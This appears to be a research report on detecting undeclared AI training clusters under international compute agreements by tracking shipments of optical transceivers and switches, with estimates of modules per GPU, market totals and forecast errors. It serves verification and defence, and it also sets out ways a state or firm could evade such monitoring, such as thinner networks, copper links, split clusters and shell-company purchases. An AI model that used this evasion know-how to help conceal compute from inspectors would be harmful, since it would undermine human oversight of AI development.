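# Can a hidden AI training cluster be detected in global shipments of optical transceivers and network switches?

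## What a monitor of transceiver and switch sales would be looking for

An AI training cluster is a large group of chips that work together to build one AI model. These chips, called accelerators, are made for AI computation and include Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Newer accelerators do more work than older ones, so researchers measure capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power.

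Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would limit what anyone may train on such clusters, mostly because they fear catastrophic risks from advanced AI. These agreements depend on knowing where the accelerators are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict version, under which nobody may keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

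Someone who wanted to break such a rule on a large scale would need a hidden cluster, meaning a group of connected accelerators that its owner was required to declare under the agreement but did not. Most ideas for finding one start from the chips, the building or the electricity. Another is to track sales of the optical transceivers and switches through which accelerators in a large cluster constantly exchange data. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of transceivers a year, but a large enough secret purchase might still stand out.

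### How a message crosses a cluster

In Cisco's (2026) design for racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four. Another nine trays hold switching chips that connect every GPU in the rack to every other, so messages between them do not have to leave the rack.

A message to a GPU in another rack first goes to a network card in the sender's tray. An optical transceiver, a module plugged into the card's port, converts the electrical signal to light and sends it down a glass fibre at up to 800 gigabits per second. At the other end, a second transceiver converts the light back into an electrical signal for a switch, a device that routes data among many ports. Cisco's main model has 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second each, which makes it a high-radix switch, meaning one with many fast ports.

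This first switch is a leaf switch, and it serves a few racks. If the receiving GPU is elsewhere, the leaf sends the message on to a spine switch, which links the leaves to one another. Two layers are enough for up to 4,608 GPUs in Cisco's design. Larger clusters need a third layer, the super-spine. A message that climbs through all three layers and comes down again crosses six fibres and five switches, and because every fibre has a transceiver at each end, it passes through twelve transceivers on the way. All this equipment together is the compute fabric, the network that lets accelerators in different racks work on one task. (How many modules a cluster needs for each accelerator is a separate calculation, since many messages share the same parts.)

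Builders prefer copper where they can use it, because it is the cheapest and least power-hungry way to connect fast machines, according to NVIDIA's *Copper DAC and LACC Cables Overview*. It works well inside the rack. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) counts 5,184 copper cables in the GB200 rack, the GB300's predecessor, and quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that transceivers and signal boosters in their place would have drawn 20 kilowatts. But copper's reach shrinks as speeds rise, because a faster signal makes the wire act more like an antenna and radiate energy away. At the newest signalling speed, according to NVIDIA, a plain copper cable reaches less than 0.7 metres and one with electronics in its ends reaches 2.5 to 3 metres. Light in a fibre reaches 500 metres or 2 kilometres, depending on the module. A few adjacent racks could therefore use copper for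 some of their links, but a hall full of racks would need fibre. Nvidia also sells switches with built-in optical parts, which need no plug-in module at the switch, and this is one reason to watch sales of switches as well as transceivers.

Training needs this expensive network because the chips must exchange results frequently. In the usual method, each group of chips processes its own share of the training data and calculates how to change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The groups then combine their results before the next step. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and one accelerator must send a two-byte correction for each, or 200 gigabytes in total. An 800-gigabit-per-second link would carry this in two seconds, while a 10-gigabit-per-second link, fast by office standards, would take 160 seconds, and training repeats the exchange many thousands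 of times. Real systems split the model among chips and send data while they compute, which reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it.

Engineers are also finding ways to train over slower links. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists low-bandwidth training among the trends that will make limits on computing power harder to maintain. This trend affects a monitor of network equipment more directly, because someone hiding a cluster can buy fewer or cheaper parts if slower links are good enough.

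### The cluster that is missing from the list

An inspector under such an agreement would begin with declared lists of clusters and their owners, locations and uses. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the inspector two tasks. The first is to check that the declared uses follow the rules. The second is to check that the declarations are complete, with no undeclared uses of known clusters and no large clusters missing from the lists. By "large" they mean the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even if the chips are spread over many sites.

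A declared cluster may be technically difficult to check, but inspectors know where it is, whereas they must first find a hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as clusters get smaller. They rely partly on figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company but had identified the facilities that house only about 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. This is a rough and very loose upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

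Satellite images help find the largest sites. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container. These judgments assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

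Electricity use is an imperfect clue to a hidden cluster. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A state could perhaps power a large cluster without using the public grid. Chips' performance per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so newer clusters need less power for the same capacity.

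Sales of network equipment leave records separate from those for chips. A cheat may have escaped the chip-tracking system by keeping back accelerators bought before the agreement or diverting some in transit. Those accelerators still need a network of transceivers and switches to train a large model together. These parts come largely from other companies, with their own invoices and shipping papers, so the cheat has to hide those purchases too.

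Ordinary data centers buy the same transceivers and switches as AI clusters. Even within Cisco's design, one switch model can serve in both the compute fabric and the separate network for storage and management, so a model number on an invoice does not reveal the switch's purpose. If an owner fails to declare a cluster that is already running, they have already bought and installed its fabric. New orders are more likely when someone takes accelerators out of storage, or gathers them from scattered sites, and has to connect them after monitoring has begun. Baker and colleagues class information from data center suppliers as a supplement to stronger methods.

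### Totals, orders and samples

A monitor could look for the missing equipment in three ways, and they call for very different data.

To check totals, the monitor collects manufacturers' figures for how many transceivers they shipped worldwide at each speed, such as 400G, 800G or 1.6T (1.6 terabits per second). It then subtracts every module it can account for as installed, stocked, spare, resold or scrapped, and the remainder is unexplained. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a regional version that uses customs records, in which a sudden surge in imports of critical components, far above what the region's declared facilities need, would point to a breach. Manufacturers wouldn't have to name their customers, which they would probably welcome, but all of them would have to report, and the monitor would need a good baseline,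 meaning the number of modules it would expect to see if nobody were cheating.

Examining orders means looking at purchases one at a time. The monitor needs to know the buyer, destination, product, quantity and date, as well as what legitimate customers usually order, so that it can recognize unusual orders. Order granularity is the level of detail at which a monitor can see purchases, from a yearly world total down to a single order with a named buyer. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of specialized AI hardware, much as American banks already report suspicious transactions. They also note that buyers could evade this by using shell companies.

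Sample-based monitoring does not require the monitor to suspect anyone. The monitor picks modules at random from a list of all those made and asks where each one is now. A module that nobody can locate, or that turns up at an undeclared site, is a sign of a possible hidden cluster. This method needs serial numbers, a complete list of modules, and the right to get an answer and check it. Arms control offers precedents for parts of this method. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that inspectors have used serial numbers to track missiles and nuclear fuel assemblies, and that they choose items at random so that a cheat cannot know which ones are safe to divert.

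### Recorded, unusual, attributable

A monitor could find a hidden cluster through a purchase only if a record of the purchase exists, the purchase looks unusual beside others, and someone can tie it to the cluster. A purchase can meet one of these conditions and fail the next.

A case from nuclear inspections shows how purchases can look suspicious without revealing their purpose. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy authority bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can be used in radiation shielding. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its use as acid filtration. Only the timing connected the barite to a reactor, because the Syrian authority stopped the deliveries after a building at a site called Dair Alzour was destroyed. Baker recounts that the IAEA included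 all this in a report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor there. The barite was one piece of the evidence, and it was informative only because inspectors already had a suspect building.

Transceivers raise the same questions, and the answers depend on the monitor's method. A local manufacturer that sells domestically and reports to nobody may leave no record that an outsider can see. Worldwide totals can show that modules are missing, but on their own they can't identify the buyer. An order names a buyer, but the buyer may be a shell company, and a large order from an unfamiliar buyer may come from a new, legitimate cloud business. Asking for the physical location of sampled modules comes closest to attribution, but a missing module may have been scrapped.

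### Detection and false alarms

No method of this kind gives certain answers, so we need two numbers to describe how well one works, its detection probability and its false alarm rate. If a kitchen smoke alarm sounds in 95 of every 100 real fires, its detection probability is 95%. If it also sounds at 6 of the 300 dinners a family cooks in a year without any fire, its false alarm rate is 2% per dinner. A more sensitive alarm would catch more fires but also raise more false alarms.

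Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If the family has one fire in ten years, it cooks about 3,000 dinners in that time and hears about 60 false alarms. A monitor of orders has the same problem, because hidden clusters are presumably rare and legitimate orders are very common. In the world totals, a false alarm might be a year in which legitimate demand grew faster than the baseline allowed for.

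How many false alarms a monitor can tolerate depends on the response to each one. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings that escalate from a request for clarification, to a demand that a country temporarily pause its clusters, to partial penalties. An agency can send a hundred requests for clarification a year, but it cannot demand that many pauses.

Any claim about the size of cluster a method can detect also needs both numbers. The detection threshold is the smallest hidden cluster that a method finds with a stated probability at a stated false-alarm rate. The claim that a method "can detect 10,000 H100e" doesn't specify whether it finds such a cluster nine times in ten or one time in ten, or how often it raises false alarms. Baker and colleagues warn that methods built on random sampling and approximation may be unable to distinguish small violations from statistical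 noise. For transceivers, the noise comes from normal fluctuations in a very large market.

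## How many transceivers and switches a hidden cluster needs

Someone monitoring transceiver sales can at best find that a certain number of modules is missing. To estimate how many accelerators those modules could connect, they have to know how many modules each accelerator needs. If 20,000 modules are missing, they could connect 5,000 accelerators at four modules each, or about 13,000 at one and a half each. Large companies build or plan networks with each of these ratios.

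### Two modules per GPU for each layer of switches

Cisco gives parts counts for its GB300 design at sizes from 144 to 73,728 GPUs. Each GPU has its own network card with an 800G port, and the number of modules follows from that.

The link from the card to a leaf switch has a module at each end, so each GPU needs two modules to reach the network. Cisco gives each leaf as much capacity up to the spine as down to the GPUs, so that all the GPUs can send data to other parts of the cluster at full speed at the same time. This requires another 800G link per GPU, with two more modules. A third layer, between the spine and the super-spine, adds another two, bringing the total to six modules per GPU.

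| Part of the compute fabric | Two layers, 4,608 GPUs | Three layers, 73,728 GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modules in the GPUs' network cards | 4,608 | 73,728 |
| Modules in leaf ports facing the GPUs | 4,608 | 73,728 |
| Modules between leaf and spine | 9,216 | 147,456 |
| Modules between spine and super-spine | 0 | 147,456 |
| **All modules** | **18,432** | **442,368** |
| **Modules per GPU** | **4** | **6** |
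| Leaf switches | 256 | 4,096 |
| Spine switches | 72 | 2,304 |
| Super-spine switches | 0 | 1,152 |
| **All switches** | **328** | **7,552** |

(Cisco reports the modules between switches as a single number. The split for the larger cluster follows from the number of ports in each layer.)

A cluster needs the third layer when the spine switches run out of ports. Cisco's design consists of two identical networks, and each GPU's card has a 400G connection to both. At 400G, a switch with 64 800G ports works as one with 128 ports. Each spine has one link to every leaf in its network, so it can serve at most 128 leaves. Cisco connects 36 GPUs to each leaf, so two layers can connect at most 128 × 36 = 4,608 GPUs.

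Adding a layer later requires a lot of re-cabling, so Cisco tells customers who expect to grow past 4,608 GPUs to build all three layers from the start. A small hidden cluster could therefore need six modules per GPU if its owner planned to expand it.

The number of switches is harder to predict than the number of modules. Cisco uses 71 switches per 1,000 GPUs in the two-layer network and between 102 and 113 in the three-layer one. But its leaves use only 36 of their 64 ports, which keeps the GPUs in each pair of racks one switch apart. Someone who wanted to buy fewer of the same switches could fill every port, and would then need about 47 per 1,000 GPUs in a two-layer network and about 78 in a three-layer one. The number of modules would stay the same, because it depends on the links. Larger switches would reduce the number of switches further. Nvidia has announced one with 512 ports of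 800G, eight times as many as Cisco's, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* (2025).

The figures above cover only the compute fabric. The separate network for storage and management adds about one fast module per GPU. Cisco's full parts list for 4,608 GPUs includes 23,220 modules of 400G or faster, or 5.0 per GPU. Its list for 36,864 GPUs, which need three layers of switches, includes 263,768, or 7.2 per GPU. The smaller cluster also needs about 74 switches beyond those in the compute fabric.

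The 800G module in a GPU's network card would be especially useful to a monitor. It has a different heat sink from the one in a switch, and Cisco sells it under its own part number. The design uses exactly one per GPU at every cluster size, so a monitor who could see sales by part number could estimate the number of GPUs without guessing how many layers the network has. This works only if the cheat follows a similar design, and the count would also include modules sold for legitimate clusters.

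### Nvidia's own numbers

NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists the parts for GB300 clusters of up to 576 GPUs. At that size, the compute fabric needs 44 switches and 2,304 transceivers, or four transceivers per GPU: 576 in the network cards, 576 in the switch ports facing them, and 1,152 on the links between switches. Cisco gives the same numbers for 576 GPUs. Including the storage and management networks raises the ratio in NVIDIA's list to about 5.8 transceivers per GPU.

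Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a higher figure in March 2025, saying that each GPU requires about six transceivers at $1,000 apiece, according to Fierce Network's *Optics, not GPUs, are Nvidia's big GTC news*. The Next Platform describes an Nvidia chart from the same week that shows 2.4 million transceivers for 400,000 GPUs, also six per GPU.

The figure of six could reflect a three-layer compute fabric, or a two-layer one with storage and management included. The size of the example suggests three layers, because two layers of 128-port switches can connect at most 8,192 GPUs, while three can connect up to 524,288.

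The agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it looks. Cisco built its design to meet Nvidia's requirements for cloud providers, so the two parts lists aren't independent. Huang was introducing switches that replace transceivers, so he had a reason to choose an example with many transceivers. Still, the network's structure determines the ratio, and anyone can check it by counting the ends of the links. Four to six transceivers per GPU is a good estimate for a cluster of Nvidia GPUs whose owner follows the standard design.

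### Networks that need fewer modules

TrendForce's *Google's High-Speed Interconnect Architecture to Push 800G+ Optical Transceiver Share Past 60%* (2026) forecasts that nearly 4 million of Google's TPUs will ship in 2026 and that Google will need over 6 million transceivers of 800G or faster for them. This is about 1.5 transceivers per TPU, a quarter of Huang's figure.

The newest of these TPUs, Ironwood, connects to neighbouring chips in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. Copper cables carry the shorter links. Between racks, Google uses optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre into another. Unlike an ordinary switch, these switches don't need a module for each link, so a connection between two racks through one of them needs only a module at each end.

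The ratio of 1.5 comes from two rounded forecasts, so it is much less certain than the ratio of four from Cisco's parts list. Some of the 6 million modules may also be for other parts of Google's data centers, in which case the TPUs need even fewer. A cheat would find this design hard to copy because it requires chips and software made for a grid, as well as optical switches for which TrendForce names a single main supplier, Lumentum. A state that designs its own accelerators might manage it, but someone with smuggled Nvidia GPUs probably would not.

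Copper cables on the shortest links and switches with built-in optics lower the count in other designs too.

A simpler way to save modules is to build a thinner network. Suppose the links between leaves and spines have a fraction *a* of the capacity of the links between GPUs and leaves, and the links between spines and super-spines have a fraction *b* of it. The number of modules per GPU is then

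modules per GPU = 2 × (1 + *a* + *b*).

In Cisco's three-layer compute fabric both fractions are 1, which gives six modules per GPU. If both were one half, the result would be four. Cisco builds a thinner network for storage and management. In the two-layer version, each leaf that serves the GPU racks has 72 links down and 16 up. A two-layer compute fabric with the same proportions would need about 2.4 modules per GPU. A thinner network slows communication between distant racks, and how much this slows training depends on how well the owner can keep heavy traffic within a rack or among neighbouring racks.

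Faster modules lower the module count without changing the network's capacity. A switch port with a 1.6T module can serve two 800G links, so the switches need half as many modules, while each GPU's network card still needs its own. The number of modules per GPU would fall from 6 to 3.5 in a three-layer network and from 4 to 2.5 in a two-layer one. NVIDIA already does this at lower speeds in the storage network, where 288 single-port 400G modules in the servers connect to 144 two-port modules in the switches. A monitor can correct for this by adding up the modules' capacity instead of counting them. The full three-layer network has 4.8 terabits per second of module capacity per GPU with either kind of module.

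### Which cluster sizes matter

The smallest relevant cluster size is 16 H100e, the registration limit in the agreement written by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. At four transceiver modules per GPU, 16 H100s would need 64 modules, far too few to notice in a market of tens of millions a year.

A cluster above the limit may not need any transceivers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. By NVIDIA's figures, a tray of four GB300 GPUs has 720 gigabytes, so two trays would exceed the limit. Copper cables are enough inside a rack, so one full rack could exceed the limit many times over without any transceivers for the compute fabric.

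MIRI added the memory limit because someone could also cheat by spreading accelerators over many small sites, each below the registration limit, and training a model over the internet. According to MIRI, this would take tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. The operation would be hard to keep secret, but monitoring transceiver shipments would have little chance of revealing it, because the operators wouldn't need to buy a large compute fabric.

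A more realistic target is a cluster of thousands of chips, the scale Baker and colleagues have in mind. A cluster of 5,000 GPUs would need 20,000 to 30,000 modules at the standard ratios. Their definition also specifies multiple months of use, and duration matters because a smaller cluster can do the same amount of computing by running longer. Network equipment can't be used to tell how long a cluster will run, because the owner buys the same modules for a month of training as for a year.

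Known smuggling gives an idea of how much hardware a determined buyer can divert. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100e, so the low end is fairly well supported. The chips went to many buyers, and there is no reason to think they are in one place.

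#### The Plan A estimate

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagines that the United States and China jointly control the world's AI chips and inspect each other's data centers. The group estimates with 80% confidence that, under such an agreement, China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. Its median estimate for the secret project is 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

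The estimate depends on China starting to divert chips a year before the agreement and doing it competently. It also depends on the United States carrying out its part competently but not obtaining unambiguous evidence of a violation. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so 0.1% to 1.4% would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author contributed to the scenario, accounts for chips by elimination. Most are in data centers that use as much electricity as entire power plants produce, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors look for the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. In this account they find 98.5% of existing chips, and the plan assumes that the other 1.5% are hidden and in use for the most dangerous purpose possible. The 1.5% figure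 is slightly above the top of the group's own range, so it is best read as a cautious round number.

Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of chips to a facility, far short of 98.5%. Governments with access to company records and the right to inspect would do much better, but nobody has tried it. If they traced 95% of chips instead of 98.5%, the hidden share would be 5% rather than 1.5%.

The 1.5 million H100e figure is also the amount of hardware that might escape the initial search for chips. It doesn't account for the chance of later discovery, so it is a suitable test for transceiver monitoring, which would be one of the later chances to find the project.

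### From accelerators to purchases

The following table is an illustration of what clusters of different sizes would have to buy for their compute fabrics.

| Accelerators | Modules at 1.5 each | Modules at 4 each | Modules at 6 each | Switches | Cost of modules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 70 | $1.5–6 million |
| 10,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 1,100 | $15–60 million |
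| 100,000 | 150,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 | $150–600 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 million | 4 million | 6 million | 100,000 | $1.5–6 billion |

The table leaves out storage, management and spare parts. The switch numbers use Cisco's ratios, with two layers of switches for 1,000 accelerators and three for the larger clusters. They don't apply to a network like Google's. A million accelerators are too many for one three-layer network of these switches, so the last row assumes the owner builds at least two.

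The owner of a larger cluster could use four modules per accelerator by accepting less network capacity between distant racks or by splitting the cluster into several separate ones. Dividing 100,000 GPUs into 22 two-layer clusters of up to 4,608 each would require 200,000 fewer modules, but the clusters could train a model together only over much slower links.

The costs are based on Huang's round figure of $1,000 per module, which is from March 2025 and doesn't distinguish between module types. The Next Platform reports, from anecdotal accounts, that transceivers and fibre make up 75% to 80% of a network's cost. If so, the whole network would cost roughly a quarter to a third more than the modules.

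The cost of transceivers is unlikely to stop anyone from building a hidden cluster. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, six modules would have added about a fifth to the cost of each chip. The number of modules is a bigger problem, because a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs hundreds of thousands of them in the standard design, and someone has to order, ship, store and install them without attracting attention.

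### Stronger chips need fewer modules

The table counts accelerators, whereas agreements and estimates usually count H100e. This matters because a more powerful chip doesn't need proportionally more modules. In Cisco's design, each GPU has one network card, and the number of modules depends on the number of cards and network layers. Faster GPUs usually get faster cards and modules, so the network carries more data through the same number of parts.

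If a hidden cluster has a capacity of *C* in H100e, each accelerator is worth *h* H100e and each needs *m* modules, then

modules = (*C* ÷ *h*) × *m*.

MIRI's definition puts an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. A GB300 GPU performs about 2,500 trillion at the same numerical precision, so 2.5 is a reasonable assumption for *h*. The Plan A median of 1.5 million H100e then comes to 600,000 GPUs, which would fill more than 8,000 racks. Their compute fabrics would need 3.6 million modules at six per GPU, or 2.4 million at four. If the network used as few modules as Google's, about 1.5 per GPU, they would need 900,000. At Cisco's three-layer ratio, the cluster would also need about 61,000 switches.

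These numbers will shrink as chips improve. The table below keeps the capacity at 1.5 million H100e and varies only the chip's performance. The last two rows show hypothetical future chips.

| H100e per accelerator | Accelerators | Modules at 1.5 each | Modules at 4 each | Modules at 6 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,500,000 | 2.25 million | 6 million | 9 million |
| 2.5 | 600,000 | 900,000 | 2.4 million | 3.6 million |
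| 5 | 300,000 | 450,000 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| 10 | 150,000 | 225,000 | 600,000 | 900,000 |

Designers may give stronger chips two network cards instead of one, which would cancel part of the decline. A cheater might also have to use older chips. Anyone who had been collecting smuggled accelerators since before 2026 would own many weaker ones and would need more modules for the same computing power.

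A monitor who finds a gap in the records will usually not know which chips the modules connect. For example, 240,000 missing modules could connect 40,000 H100s at six modules each, for a capacity of 40,000 H100e. They could also connect 160,000 accelerators as strong as a GB300 GPU at 1.5 modules each, for a capacity of 400,000 H100e.

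## How many transceivers are shipped, and how much the number swings

To conclude that 240,000 modules are missing, a monitor needs to know how many modules manufacturers shipped and how many the declared data centers should have bought. Both numbers are uncertain, for different reasons.

Estimates of how many modules manufacturers have already shipped contain measurement error, most of which better records would remove. Demand from legitimate customers also swings, and these swings would remain even with perfect records from every manufacturer. They are currently much larger than the measurement error.

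### The latest counts

The market research firm Cignal AI (2026) estimates that manufacturers shipped over 42 million data-center modules of 400G or faster in 2025, up more than 80% from 2024. In a later report, Cignal AI (2026) said they shipped almost 20 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone, up 145% from a year earlier. Most of these were 800G modules.

The growth rate implies that about 8 million modules shipped in the first quarter of 2025. Cignal AI (2026) reported that quarterly shipments first passed 10 million in the third quarter, which leaves roughly 13 or 14 million for the fourth. Quarterly shipments thus rose by about 6 million between the first and fourth quarters. At four to six modules per GPU, 6 million modules could connect between 1 million and 1.5 million GPUs.

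Cignal AI also reports record revenue for the second quarter of 2026, with 1.6T modules shipping in volume, but its public summary doesn't include the number of modules shipped. If shipments only held at the first quarter's pace, the year's total would be about 80 million.

### Why the totals disagree

TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026) gives a larger total, with shipments growing from 26.5 million in 2023 to over 92 million in 2026. It doesn't specify which speeds it includes, but TrendForce's *Optical Transceiver Shipments Projected to Grow by 56.5% in 2025* (2025) gives a 2023 figure of only 6.4 million for modules of 400G and faster. About three quarters of the 26.5 million must therefore have been slower modules, which a monitor looking for AI clusters would mostly ignore.

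A third series, in TrendForce's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025), covers only 800G and above.

| Source and what it counts (millions of modules) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrendForce, speeds not specified | 26.5 | – | – | over 92 (forecast) |
| TrendForce, 400G and faster | 6.4 | 20.4 | 31.9 (forecast) | – |
| TrendForce, 800G and faster | – | – | 24 (forecast) | nearly 63 (forecast) |
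| Cignal AI, 400G and faster, data centers | – | about 23 (implied) | over 42 | almost 20 in the first quarter |

The fairest estimates to compare are those for 400G and faster in 2024, because both firms made them after the year ended. Cignal AI's growth rate implies about 23 million modules, and TrendForce estimates 20.4 million. The gap of nearly 3 million is about 14% of the lower figure, which is a reasonable first guess at the measurement error in public data, although it comes from one pair of numbers. The gap is also about the number of modules that the secret project in Plan A would need for its compute fabrics.

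Dollar estimates differ too. LightCounting, another market research firm, estimates that sales for AI clusters were $16.5 billion in 2025 and will be $26 billion in 2026, according to Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*. This covers Ethernet transceivers (the type most data centers use) of 100G and above, as well as co-packaged optics (CPO), which are optical parts built into the switch itself. Cignal AI's figure for 2025 is over $19 billion, but it covers all data-center optical components, not only those for AI. *GPU는 쌓이는데 연결할 게 없어…AI 시대 귀해진 '광통신'* (권, 2026) reports that Bank of America's figure for the whole transceiver market is under $13 billion. That estimate has the broadest label but is the lowest of the three, so definitions can't explain the whole difference.

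TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives exactly the same figures as LightCounting for 2025 sales and the 2026 forecast. Independent estimates would be unlikely to match on both, so it is safer to treat the two as one estimate. Secondhand figures can also be wrong. *The Laser Ceiling*, by nexusfinance, credits LightCounting with a figure of about $5 billion for 2024 and 60% growth in each of the next two years. But for 60% growth to bring sales to $16.5 billion in 2025, the 2024 figure would have to be about $10 billion.

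Dollar figures are also hard to convert into numbers of modules. Dividing Cignal AI's $19 billion by its 42 million modules gives about $450 each, less than half the $1,000 that Nvidia's chief executive quoted in 2025. Even $450 is probably too high as an average, because the revenue includes slower modules that the unit count leaves out. A $26 billion market would be 58 million modules at $450 each, but 37 million at $700.

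### How analysts arrive at a total

Cignal AI tracks the sales of 40 individual companies, from Innolight, the largest maker of data-center modules, to Sumitomo Osaka Cement, which also makes optical parts. Publicly traded companies have to publish their revenue, but they rarely publish shipments at each speed. An analyst usually has to estimate those shipments using estimated prices and whatever information suppliers and customers will share. If the estimated price is 10% too low, the estimated number of modules will be about 11% too high.

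It isn't always clear which company's sales a module belongs to. Cignal AI ranks Nvidia among the leading suppliers of 800G modules, but its list of companies doesn't include Nvidia. The list also leaves out Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer whose main customers, according to 권, include Nvidia, Cisco and Amazon. When one company makes a module and another sells it, a careless count could include it twice or miss it. Cignal AI presumably has a rule for this, and other firms may have a different one.

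Small manufacturers are easier to miss, and they are gaining customers. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* relays LightCounting's August 2026 finding that cloud companies now buy from five to seven suppliers, up from two or three. CIG, one of the suppliers it describes as having sharply higher profits, is also absent from Cignal AI's list.

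Analysts can check their totals against capital spending by the five largest cloud companies. LightCounting puts sales of optics at 2.7% of that spending in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026. This check would catch only large errors, because nobody outside these companies knows the true share precisely enough to tell 2.7% from 3.1%, and that difference changes the sales estimate by 15% for the same total spending.

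Lasers offer another check, because every module needs at least one. Manufacturers are doubling their capacity for the two main types to about 50.7 million lasers a month in 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers*. If every module had eight lanes and one laser per lane, that would be enough for 6.3 million modules a month, close to the 6.6 million a month implied by Cignal AI's count for the first quarter of 2026. The match is partly luck, since many newer modules share a laser between several lanes and factories don't always run at full capacity. Still, three companies are expected to have 55% of the laser market, so a monitor would have far fewer firms to audit than if it started from the modules.

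Under an agreement, manufacturers could report how many transceivers they shipped, with serial numbers. This would eliminate the guesswork about prices and most of the double counting. The remaining measurement error would come from manufacturers who lied or were overlooked.

### Switches

The public data on switches is worse, because analysts mostly publish revenue rather than the number shipped. IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) puts sales of data-center Ethernet switches at $10.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 61% from a year earlier. Switches with 800G ports made up 35.8% of those sales, or about $3.6 billion. IDC doesn't give the number of switches, which is hard to estimate from revenue because switches vary widely in size and price.

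Manufacturers shipped more than 20 million 800G ports within about three years of the first one, according to the research firm Dell'Oro Group, as cited in the equipment vendor Dimifiber's *800G Ethernet Upgrade Guide*. If every switch had 64 ports, like Cisco's main model, this would be about 310,000 switches. Arista alone was shipping 800G ports at a rate of nearly 3 million a year in mid-2025, according to Lightwave's *Generative AI was a 1H25 growth engine* (2025). On the same assumption, this is about 47,000 switches a year.

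A reliable count of switch ports would help check the number of modules. In Cisco's two-layer compute fabric, three of the four modules per GPU sit in switch ports, and in the three-layer fabric five of the six do, so there should be 20% to 33% more modules than occupied ports. Empty ports and modules that serve two ports at once would complicate the comparison.

Switch sales also give an idea of how much of the market is unrelated to training. In July 2025, Dell'Oro Group forecast that nearly 90 million 800G and 1.6T ports would go into ordinary data-center networks over five years, and more than three times as many into the networks that connect accelerators. If so, up to a quarter of the fastest ports will be in ordinary networks, and an inspector would have to include those ports in the baseline. In the second quarter of 2026, spending on switches for accelerator networks exceeded spending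 on switches for ordinary networks for the first time, according to Dell'Oro figures published in Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*.

### A record of missed forecasts

Even if the measurement problem were solved, a monitor would still need to predict how many modules honest customers will buy, and professional forecasters have a poor record of predicting this.

Purchases by cloud companies dominate the market, and sales of Ethernet transceivers fell in 2019 because those companies cut their spending. Sales of all transceivers then grew by 17% in 2020 and 10% in 2021. In October 2022, LightCounting expected growth of 14% that year and 4% in 2023 (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *LightCounting*, 2022). But the cloud companies cut their spending again at the end of 2022, and by April 2023 LightCounting forecast that total sales would fall by about 1% that year and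 Ethernet transceiver sales by 10% (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *LightCounting*, 2023).

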